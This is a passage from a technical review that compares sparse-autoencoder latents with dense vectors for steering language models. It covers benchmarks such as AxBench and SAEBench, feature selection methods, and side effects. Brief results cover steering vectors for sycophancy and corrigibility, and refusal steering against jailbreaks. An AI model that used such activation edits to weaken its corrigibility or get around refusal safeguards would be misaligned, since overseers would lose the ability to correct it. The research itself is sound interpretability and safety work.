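where Pⱼ is the current probability of prototype j. Each step therefore moves z along differences between average codes and changes every latent on which those averages differ, so the experiment doesn't test edits to a single latent. Moving away from the other prototypes also increases P(target), which means that the objective rewards some of the drift. And each autoencoder's drift is a distance in its own code space, so equal drift in two autoencoders need not mean equal changes in the text.

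A second comparison does measure the text. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas applied the same optimisation directly to the query vectors, without an autoencoder. Across three models and three kinds of path, the sparse version succeeded more often in all nine cases, but only by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. It also produced invalid paths less often, by 0.5 to 6.6 points. With about 3,000 test mazes, most of the individual differences in success could be due to chance, but their consistency suggests a small real advantage. The sparse version did better even though it replaced each query vector with an imperfect reconstruction. However, the same step size can produce edits of different strength in the two spaces, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of sparsity.

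The way an edit is computed can matter more than sparsity. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the researchers compared two edits to Qwen's query vectors, neither of which used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Adding a fixed vector changed the next-word probabilities by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.031, where zero means the distributions are identical. Gradient-based edits changed them by 0.002 and scored higher on the test (0.741 against 0.708). If an experiment compared optimised edits to an SAE's code with a fixed dense vector, some of the SAE's apparent advantage would come from how the edits were computed.

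### Random atoms

If SAEs give good edits because their atoms match the model's own features, an SAE with random atoms should give much worse edits. Korznikov and colleagues trained such SAEs, with 73,728 latents, on Gemma 2 2B. They fixed the atoms at random directions and trained the encoder.

They tested edits with RAVEL, a benchmark of factual attributes. To make the model place Paris in Japan, one encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies some of Tokyo's latent values into the code for Paris, and decodes the result. A trained mask determines which latents to copy. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

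Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL at the higher numbers of active latents, and those with random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62. Learning the atoms improved the edits, but most of the score didn't depend on learned atoms. This is probably because the trained mask can combine some of the tens of thousands of latents into a useful direction, even if no single atom is meaningful. RAVEL scores are therefore weak evidence about edits to one latent.

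A third version scored up to 0.78, better than the ordinary SAEs. Its atoms could move during training as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that editing scores can't distinguish learned features from random ones. But an atom can learn a good part of a feature within the 0.8 limit, so the version with fixed atoms is the cleaner control. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, and in 2,304 dimensions nearly all directions are close to perpendicular.

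### A penalty on overlapping atoms

Miller and colleagues tested the remedy that their bound on interference suggests, which is to make the atoms overlap less. They proceeded as follows:

1. Take a public TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, and let 20 be active at a time.
2. Train it further on mathematics problems, adding λ times the sum of the squared inner products between atoms to the loss. To save computation, each step uses only 1,024 randomly chosen atoms.
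3. Insert the SAE after layer 13 of 26, so that everything the later layers receive passes through it.
4. Freeze the atoms, and fine-tune the language model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder on the same problems.

They did this for λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They started all four versions from the same SAE, and each latent they examined kept its meaning, so they could make the same edits in every version.

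Miller and colleagues identified 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 word problems about men or boys. They put each name into each problem and then edited the latents to swap it for each of the 11 others, which gives 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 examples. Wherever the old name's latent was active, they set it to zero and set the new name's latent to 200.

The new name appeared in 62.2% of outputs without the penalty, and the rate rose with every increase in λ, reaching 74.9% at the strongest penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in every version, so the penalty helped with inserting a concept but made little difference to removing one. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly, but this is a weak test of side effects because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the answers don't depend on the character's name.

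They also measured side effects more directly. One measure is the share of the unedited output's tokens that reappear in the same order after the edit, which should be high if only the name changes. The other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the latents active in the two outputs, which should be low.

| Penalty λ | Tokens kept | Divergence between latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
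| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures, while the two weaker penalties did worse. The confidence intervals for the strongest penalty and no penalty overlap slightly for tokens kept and don't overlap for divergence, but they account only for the choice of examples. Each λ had only one training run, and the weaker penalties worsened the results by more than the strongest improved them, so variation between runs could explain the improvement. Divergence was also lower for swaps of places and animals, but testing more concepts on the same models can't rule out luck in training. The evidence that the penalty improves the insertion of names is much stronger, because the gain is large and grows steadily with λ.

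All four versions went through the same adaptation of the language model, so comparing them is fair. But the adaptation limits what the experiment implies for ordinary steering, because the later layers could adjust to the new atoms and received only what the SAE could reconstruct. The experiment therefore shows that a model and a dictionary trained to fit together can be easier to edit, but not that an overlap penalty would improve edits to an unadapted model, whose own feature directions would overlap as much as before.

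An example from Miller and colleagues shows how much later layers contribute to an edit. In an arithmetic problem about someone who writes letters, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one that responds to aquariums. The model still got the right answer, but it called the letter-writer "Aquaman", a name nobody would have predicted from the texts that activate the aquarium latent.

### Stability and steering success

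In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook measured agreement between seeds and steering success in the same experiment. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, with and without a penalty on squared weights. They held the atoms at length one, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder vectors. With the penalty, the share of working latents whose atom and encoder vector both recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

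The steering test used SAEs with 40 active latents and sampled 300 working latents from each. A language model described the latents, and the researchers steered with those that received a valid description. They added five times the latent's atom while the model continued each of three prompts. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the steered text was closer to the description than the unsteered text was. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty (57 of 900 texts) and 13.0% with it (72 of 555).

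The two rates have different denominators because all 300 latents from the ordinary SAE received a valid description, but only 185 from the regularised one did. Without a description, an intervention has no target. If we count the missing 115 as failures, the second rate falls to 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could be due to chance. The penalty therefore improved the latents that people could describe, but a randomly chosen working latent was hardly more useful than one from the ordinary SAE.

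About 90% of the regularised SAE's latents also collapsed, leaving 1,699 working latents. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from this smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not train one. They could rule out lower overlap as the cause, because the average absolute cosine between working atoms was almost the same in both SAEs (0.043 and 0.042).

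The ordinary SAE was also unusually unstable. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents recurred across SAEs with 64 active latents trained on a version of the same model, although they compared only the atoms. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a poor baseline.

A better test of stability would compare latents within one SAE that recur in other runs with those that don't, at matched frequency and strength. If recurring latents steered better, dictionary size couldn't be the reason. The test should also measure off-target effects, since a success rate covers only the intended concept.

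### Two tests of selective removal

Larger comparisons of SAEs often use two tests from *SAEBench* (2025), the benchmark collection that Nelson and colleagues used for their more stable SAEs. Both tests set chosen latents to zero and measure the effect on linear probes. According to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), the tests add the SAE's reconstruction error back, as the usual clamping procedure does.

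Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with data in which two properties go together. Suppose the professors in a set of biographies are all men and the nurses are all women. A probe trained on these texts to recognise professions will partly rely on gender. The test then finds the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, sets them to zero, and applies the profession probe to balanced data without retraining it. The score is

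SCR = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy before) / (accuracy lost to the correlation)

so 1 means that the edit recovers all the lost accuracy and 0 means that it recovers none.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a dataset with several classes and trains one probe for each. Setting the latents for one class to zero should make that class's probe less accurate and leave the others alone:

TPP = (average drop in the targeted probes' accuracy) − (average drop in the other probes' accuracy)

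A low TPP score can mean that the edit affected every class equally or that it had little effect. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, each test uses two datasets and removes between 2 and 500 latents, and the standard SCR score is measured with ten removed.

Nelson and colleagues ran both tests on their four SAEs for Pythia-160M. After the first row, each SAE in the table adds one change to the one above it. R(S) measures the overlap within small groups of atoms.

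| SAE | Overlap of supports between runs | R(S) | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.398 | 0.183 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| Signed codes | 0.631 | 0.183 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.526 | 0.114 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| With multistep encoder | 0.375 | 0.132 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

The plain TopK SAE scored highest on spurious correlation removal (SCR), although its codes agreed much less between runs than those of the signed SAE. The multistep SAE reconstructed activations most accurately but had the lowest SCR score. So neither stability between runs nor reconstruction accuracy predicted how well an SAE removed spurious correlations.

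Nelson and colleagues note that comparing TopK with signed codes may favour TopK on SCR. In an SAE with non-negative codes, zero means that a property is absent. With signed codes, one latent can represent opposite properties with positive and negative values, so zero is only the midpoint between them. The second and third rows avoid this problem because both use signed codes and differ only in the overlap penalty. Less overlap improved both scores in that comparison, even though the SAE became less stable. The language model stayed the same throughout, so this is in one respect a cleaner test of overlap than the name swaps. But the scores differed by only 0.018 in SCR and 0.012 in TPP, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider benchmarks on language models too noisy to tell improved SAE designs apart.

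*Aligned Training*, by Brzozowski and Chung, gives a more favourable result for stability. Their method forces the inner product of each latent's encoder vector and atom to equal one, which makes atoms agree better between seeds. It raised SCR on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training scored slightly better up to about 110 active latents and worse above that. The method also improved reconstruction and left almost no latents dead, so the higher scores could come from either of these changes or from the better agreement between seeds.

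Both tests measure the information a probe can extract from an activation, not the text the model generates. They also compare SAEs only with one another, so even a high score wouldn't show that an SAE removes a concept more selectively than projecting out a dense direction.

### Filtering a dense vector

Another approach keeps the dense vector but uses an SAE to remove noise from it. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) start from texts labelled as having or lacking a concept. They encode each text's activation with the SAE and score each latent by the difference between its average values on the two sets, divided by a measure of its variation within them. They multiply the k highest-scoring latents by a factor m, decode, and add the reconstruction error back. They then compute the concept vector from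 these altered activations, using either a difference in means or a linear probe.

Because decoding is linear and the error returns unchanged, the new difference-in-means vector is

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ (mean of zⱼ over P − mean of zⱼ over N) dⱼ

where the sum covers the k selected latents. The method therefore removes nothing from v. It adds a large multiple of the part that the selected latents explain, with m between 10 and 100, so the rest of v matters less in proportion. If an unwanted property separates the two sets of texts as clearly as the concept does, its latents will also score highly, and the method will amplify them too. It reduces noise in the sample but doesn't correct a confounded one.

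Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts each. The success rate is how much steering increases the share of outputs that show the desired behaviour.

| Concept | Difference in means | Filtered | Linear probe | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Myopic reward | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
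| Political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

Zhao and colleagues summarise the gains as 4 to 16%, although the gain for corrigibility with the difference in means is only 2 points. With 50 prompts, a 2-point gain is one output and a 6-point gain is three. The filtered method also has two extra settings, and they tried seven values of k and five of m on this model. Choosing the best of 35 combinations could by itself produce a gain of a few points, unless they used separate prompts to choose. Still, filtering helped in all twelve comparisons, and the larger gains are harder to explain by the choice of settings.

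As a control, Zhao and colleagues also amplified latents outside the top k. Steering success usually fell, so the gains depend on which latents are amplified, not merely on making some part of the vector larger. In some cases, though, success stayed about the same. They suggest that the SAE had spread the concept over more latents than they selected.

### Why SAEs misread steering vectors

A more obvious way to filter a steering vector is to pass it through the SAE, keep the latents that look relevant, and decode. Earlier attempts often produced vectors that no longer steered well. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) identifies two reasons unrelated to the quality of the atoms. It studies a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), computed from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B.

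SAE encoders are designed to take activations as input, but a steering vector v is a difference between activations. For an activation x, the encoder computes latent i from uᵢ · x + bᵢ, where uᵢ is the latent's encoder direction and bᵢ is its bias. The bias cancels when we subtract this quantity for one activation from the same quantity for another, so the correct change is uᵢ · v. Encoding v directly gives uᵢ · v + bᵢ instead, and the bias dominates because v is much shorter than a typical activation. Mayne and colleagues showed this by encoding a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest latents for the zero vector were also among the five strongest for the corrigibility steering vector, with similar values. The top latent had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zero vector.

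Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Activations contain a component that is present regardless of the text, and the encoder's biases compensate for it. The top latent, for example, has a bias of about 86, which cancels a strongly negative contribution from ordinary activations. Subtracting activations removes this component, and rescaling the difference can't restore it.

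The other reason is that most SAEs don't allow negative coefficients. A steering vector should reduce some features as well as increase others. Of the latents active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% responded more strongly to the negative set. Their true coefficients are therefore negative, but the SAE sets them to zero.

An SAE can also represent a negative component of a steering vector as a positive activation of a different latent. One latent was strongly active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector points away from its atom. A second latent, whose atom has a cosine of −0.82 with the first, was active in the SAE's decomposition of the vector, although it rarely responded to either set of prompts. A reader would think that the vector adds the second latent's concept when it actually suppresses the first's.

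Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the codes. This gives the encoder the kind of input it was trained on and allows negative differences. Zhao and colleagues also encode activations rather than the finished vector, so their method avoids both problems. But subtracting codes means each difference contains the errors of two encodings instead of one.

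## Steering benchmarks that compare latents with dense directions

Unlike SAEBench, AxBench (Wu et al., January 2025) compares latents, dense directions, fine-tuning and plain prompting on the same test. The latents did badly. Several groups have since argued that this was because the latents were poorly chosen, not because of a problem with the SAEs.

### How AxBench scores an edit

The concepts in AxBench come from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE latents with automatically written descriptions. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions of Gemma Scope latents for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Every concept therefore has its own latent, which seems to favour the SAE, but the descriptions summarise what activates a latent, and some of them are wrong. The positive training texts follow the descriptions, so a dense vector learns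 the described concept even when the latent represents something else.

The steered model answers ten everyday instructions per concept, half of them reserved for scoring. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), whether it relates to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

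which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen give rated answers that show how the scoring works. With a latent for alcohol amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. This answer was rated C = 2, I = 2 and F = 1, for a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a latent for China amplified, the model described Beijing when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. That answer was rated C = 2, I = 0 and F = 1, so it scored zero, although an ordinary average would have given it 1.

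The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for three ratings of 1, and the highest is 2. If a method averages 0.165, then between 8% and 17% of its answers scored above zero. Methods on AxBench therefore differ mostly in how often their edits avoid a zero.

### Latents against dense directions and prompts

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
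| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

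For the prompting baseline, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a single dense vector that detects the concept and, when added to the activations, makes the positive examples more likely.

The methods in the last five rows all add a multiple of one vector at one layer. ReFT-r1 scores more than three times as high as the SAE latents, so a single vector can steer much better than these latents do. But steering scores differ even more among dense directions than between dense directions and latents. The probe's direction detects concepts well but steers worse than a latent.

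The difference in means clearly outperforms the latents in the earlier layer of each model and slightly outperforms them in the later layer. Compared concept by concept on the 9B model, it beat the latent 64% of the time at layer 20 and 52% of the time at layer 31. The SAEs were at a disadvantage on the 2B model because the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the base model, while AxBench steers the instruction-tuned one.

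Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions, which tend to be about single tokens and miss more abstract properties. The benchmark evaluates an atom and its description together, so a low score could be due to either or both.

### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that some latents mainly detect patterns in the input while others mainly influence the output, and that only the second kind is useful for steering. To tell the two kinds apart, they first multiply a latent's atom by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the atom would promote if no later layers processed it.

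The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that also appear in this list. To get the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly. They then take the highest-ranked token t from the list and compute

(1 − rank of t / vocabulary size) × probability of t

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. This takes one or two passes through the model and no labelled data.

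In Gemma 2 2B, high input scores are common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third, and few latents have both. For example, a layer 8 latent that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate amplification had no visible effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 latent for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

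In their own steering test, Arad and colleagues count how often the 20 listed tokens appear in the generated text. Keeping only latents with high output scores roughly doubled this count. That is almost what the output score measures, so AxBench provides a more independent check. They reran it on Gemma 2 9B:

| Latents kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
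| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the last row with the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues published (0.191 and 0.140). Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher than AxBench's because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings and then averages across answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five answers and then take the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one fluent answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and another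 follows the instruction but omits the concept. Both score zero under AxBench's rule. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for a score of 1.2.

This matters because the scores for the difference in means and the other baselines are copied from the original paper. At layer 31, even the unfiltered latents score more than twice as high as the published difference in means (0.158), which is hard to believe because the two were nearly equal under the original scoring. Filtering also removes concepts, so the filtered averages cover only the latents that passed, while the dense vectors were scored on all 500 concepts. The comparison doesn't filter the dense vectors, although one could compute their output scores in the same way.

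The improvement over unfiltered latents is still useful to practitioners, since the check takes few resources. The check suits concepts that have their own vocabulary, such as hair. It is less clear that it would find a latent for caution or irony, because no list of 20 tokens captures those concepts.

### Latents labelled from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replace the automatic descriptions with labels that people wrote. They take posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and record the share of each post's tokens on which a latent is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, they count the latent as predicting a given tag for the post, and they score these predictions against the real tags. They drop rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

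They then steered Gemma 2 9B with each latent towards its tag, at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the average AxBench score was close to the published figure for LoRA, about 0.6, though prompting still did better. Randomly chosen latents, used with their Neuronpedia descriptions, scored about as low as those Wu and colleagues reported, so the improvement doesn't come from a more generous set-up.

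Part of the gain comes from easier concepts. A tag such as "baseball" is simpler to write about than many Neuronpedia descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with tags. But on the concept rating alone, the latents nearly matched prompting with tags, whereas they were far behind with Neuronpedia descriptions. Better labels therefore seem to explain much of the gain.

Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is surprising given the results of Arad and colleagues. A latent that is active on many of a post's tokens probably tracks the post's topic, and topic latents may influence what the model writes more than single-word latents do. So the tags may have picked out useful latents without any test of the latents' effects.

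Jørgensen and Hansen also tune the strength for each latent separately. AxBench already chose a strength for each concept, according to Wu and colleagues, though Jørgensen and Hansen present their tuning as a departure from it. The difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, so their choices are less noisy.

The method didn't carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, where steering with the public SAEs did not work well. The judge also made mistakes. For example, when a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave the output a zero for the concept.

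### Same labels for both methods

When researchers use labelled data to choose latents, the SAE no longer has the advantage of needing no labels, and the natural comparison is with a dense vector computed from the same labels. Jørgensen and Hansen did not compute one. They took their reference scores for LoRA and the difference in means from AxBench, which used other concepts, other layers and far fewer labelled texts. They also tested only the 50 best matches between tags and latents in each forum, which favours the SAE. This is a reasonable way to show that some latents steer well, but it can't show that they steer better than a difference in means between posts with the tag and posts without it. Someone who needs one particular concept may also find no matching latent.

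AxBench includes a comparison in which latents and the difference in means use the same labelled texts. For the row "SAE latent chosen with labels", Wu and colleagues used the 144 training texts to find the latent that best separates positive from negative examples. This made the latents much better at detection: the chance that a latent ranks a text with the concept above one without it rose from 0.70 to 0.92, close to the 0.94 of the difference in means. Their steering score did not improve, going from 0.165 to 0.157, while the difference in means scored 0.239. However, Wu and colleagues chose latents by what activates them, the criterion that Arad and colleagues blame for poor steering.

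A second comparison favours the SAE, though the SAE method uses many latents at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) ranks latents by how differently they respond to positive and negative examples, then adds up the atoms of the top k, weighted by each latent's average activation. It compares four ranking methods with the plain difference in means on three tasks: following the prompt when it conflicts with the model's knowledge, changing sentiment, and reducing toxicity.

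| Success rate (%) | Llama 2 7B: conflicts | Llama: sentiment | Llama: toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts | Gemma: sentiment | Gemma: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference in means | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Lowest of four SAE rankings | 68.5 | 45.1 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.4 | 71.3 |
| Highest of four SAE rankings | 70.0 | 65.6 | 80.8 | 59.8 | 50.0 | 73.8 |

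The SAE vectors beat the dense vector in every column except conflicts on Gemma, where all four did slightly worse. Some of the gains came with less fluent text, as expected from a stronger edit. On Llama, the ranking that did best on toxicity raised sentiment success to 59.7% but lowered fluency from 4.37 to 3.98. The ranking that reached 65.6% sentiment success had a fluency of 4.26, so a stronger edit alone is unlikely to explain that result.

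These edits change many latents at once. Liu and colleagues tried between 100 and 1,500, and the resulting vector resembles a difference in means from which an SAE has removed the less relevant parts, much like the filtered vectors of Zhao and colleagues. The results support using a dictionary to clean up a dense direction more than they support steering with single latents.

They also show that ranking latents one by one is a poor way to choose a set. Success levelled off or fell as k grew. With k = 100, replacing the lower half of the selection with latents drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150 sometimes did better than the original. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several similar latents and only some of them rank highly. They therefore add the nearest neighbours of the top latents, measured by the cosine between atoms, and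 weight each neighbour by that cosine. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points. If feature splitting is the cause, a single atom often captures only part of the direction a researcher wants.

### Reasoning and output format

Xie compared single latents with difference-in-means vectors on tasks that a program can score, which avoids the problems of using a judge. For mathematics, the dense vector is the average difference between activations with and without worked examples in the prompt. The latent is one that ranks among the most active only when the examples are present. The steered models solve problems without examples in the prompt.

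| Accuracy (%) | No steering | Difference in means | One latent | Matching first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 2B | 5.8 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| SVAMP, 2B | 39.6 | 40.3 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K, 9B | 22.3 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| SVAMP, 9B | 64.7 | 54.5 | 68.6 | 67.5 |

GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of school mathematics problems, and both models are Gemma 2 models. The latent also beat the dense vector with both models on two further sets, so it did better in seven of eight comparisons.

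The last column weakens this result because it shows that the experiment largely compares the effects of different opening words. Xie noticed that the latent acts much like a single word placed at the start of the answer, "Since" for the 2B model and "to" for the 9B model. Adding that word alone gave accuracies within about one percentage point of the latent's in all eight cases. The dense vectors made the models begin with "If" or "First", and adding those words reproduced their accuracies to within about three points. Adding "First" lowered the 9B model's accuracy on SVAMP to 55.6%, so mixed features aren't needed to explain the dense vector's poor result there.

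Results on format instructions were mixed. The dense vector made Gemma 2 9B write valid JSON in 97.6% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the best latent. The dense vector was also slightly better at making the model write in lower case (95.6% against 92.2%), but the latent did better on upper case (81.6% against 65.5%). The two were about equal on requests to answer in a particular language. No latent worked for including a given word, because nearly the same latents were active with and without the instruction.

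Neuronpedia describes the lower-case latent as responding to punctuation and other symbols that structure conversations, and the upper-case latent as responding to rules in user agreements. Neither description mentions letter case, so the descriptions would not have led anyone to choose these latents.

### Interpretability as a guide to steering

SAEs whose latents are easier to describe may also be better for steering, even if individual descriptions mislead. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 SAEs of five types, at six sparsity levels, across three models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering by applying the AxBench procedure to 100 latents from each SAE.

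Kendall's τ between the SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This statistic is the share of SAE pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. So for two of the SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

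The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with τ = 0.54 at about 50 active latents. τ fell to 0.18 at 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. It averaged 0.17 across groups of equal sparsity, and the interval included zero. Some of the overall agreement may therefore exist because sparsity affects both scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference to steering, but they compared fewer SAEs.

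Even this weak link is partly due to the method. The steering test measures whether the text contains the described concept, so a latent with a poor description tends to fail for that reason alone.

The same study selects latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. In the earlier version, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, report the following average steering scores:

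| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They divided the ranked latents into groups, steered with each group and kept the best one for each SAE. Some of the gain in the last row therefore comes from selecting on steering performance. But both selection methods nearly double the score or more than double it without changing the SAEs, which supports Arad and colleagues' view that most latents are poor tools for steering but a minority are good.

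After latents were selected for their effect on the output, interpretability was no longer linked to steering performance. The 2025 version reports a correlation near zero between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, but this gain is a doubtful measure because an SAE that starts with a high score has less room to improve. The 2026 version uses the steering score after selection instead and also reports a correlation near zero. So once a researcher has tested which latents affect the output, an easily described latent is not a safer choice.

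### One latent with many effects

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a clear description predicts so little. The researchers removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts. At the layer of the edit, the change always points along the same atom. They checked whether the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, measured at the end of the model, also pointed in one direction.

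The latents' effects almost never had one consistent direction. Across three SAEs, only 25 of 10,632 latents associated with facts about cities and countries had such effects, though between 14% and 36% of the latents in each SAE had effects confined to a few directions. For tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only three of 239 selections of latents had a consistent direction.

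A latent that helps the model copy has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the output should vary with the prompt. These latents still matter to the model. Removing nine of them together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine comparable latents left it at about 94%. So a latent can be interpretable and important even if steering with it doesn't promote the same output across prompts.

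This challenges the idea that an isolated feature has a predictable effect, but it gives no reason to prefer dense directions. A dense vector passes through the same later layers, and Hoang and colleagues did not test one. They studied removal at only one layer of one model, and removed latents from the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Large amplifications might have more uniform effects, since they can overwhelm the context.

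### Costs to general ability

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues amplified latents connected with refusal in Phi-3 Mini to make it resist harmful requests. The model resisted more jailbreak attempts, including multi-turn ones, but its performance dropped across general benchmarks, even on harmless questions unrelated to refusal.

A latent's threshold offers no protection in this case, because amplification also affects tokens on which the latent is inactive. Amplifying it only where it is already active would leave most harmless prompts unaffected, but would not help against attacks that succeed by keeping it inactive. Showing that a latent has fewer side effects than a dense vector would require comparing the two at the same refusal rate.

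AxBench comes closer to such a comparison. Wu and colleagues plot each method's concept rating against its instruction rating as the edit gets stronger. At any given instruction rating, the dense vector from ReFT-r1 has the highest concept rating, so its lead over latents doesn't come from stronger edits that make the model follow instructions less well. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs, call latent steering "controlled" damage and think this makes it less useful in production.

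### Effects that the benchmarks don't measure

AxBench's ratings would miss most off-target effects. For the instruction rating, Arad and colleagues prompted the judge to consider only whether the answer is on the same topic as the instruction, regardless of how informative it is. A false answer on the right topic can get full marks, and so can an answer that includes the concept but is also more flattering or more biased, as happened when steering a gender-bias latent raised age bias in Anthropic's study. Detecting such changes requires separate tests for concepts that the steering was not meant to change, and none of these benchmarks includes them.

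The benchmarks also mostly test amplification, where a latent's threshold is no advantage. A benchmark for removing concepts could turn out differently.

Finally, Xie, like Wu and colleagues, tunes and scores each method on the same kind of prompt. A dense vector that relies on a quirk of its training texts may still work on such prompts, and a latent that avoids the quirk gets no credit for it.

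## Tests on shifted data and spurious correlations

If sparse edits generalise better than dense ones, the difference should appear when the kind of text changes or when a correlation in the labelled examples no longer holds. Few steering benchmarks create these conditions. Most studies that create them test only dense vectors or use latents to detect a concept rather than change it.

### Dense vectors that steer the wrong way

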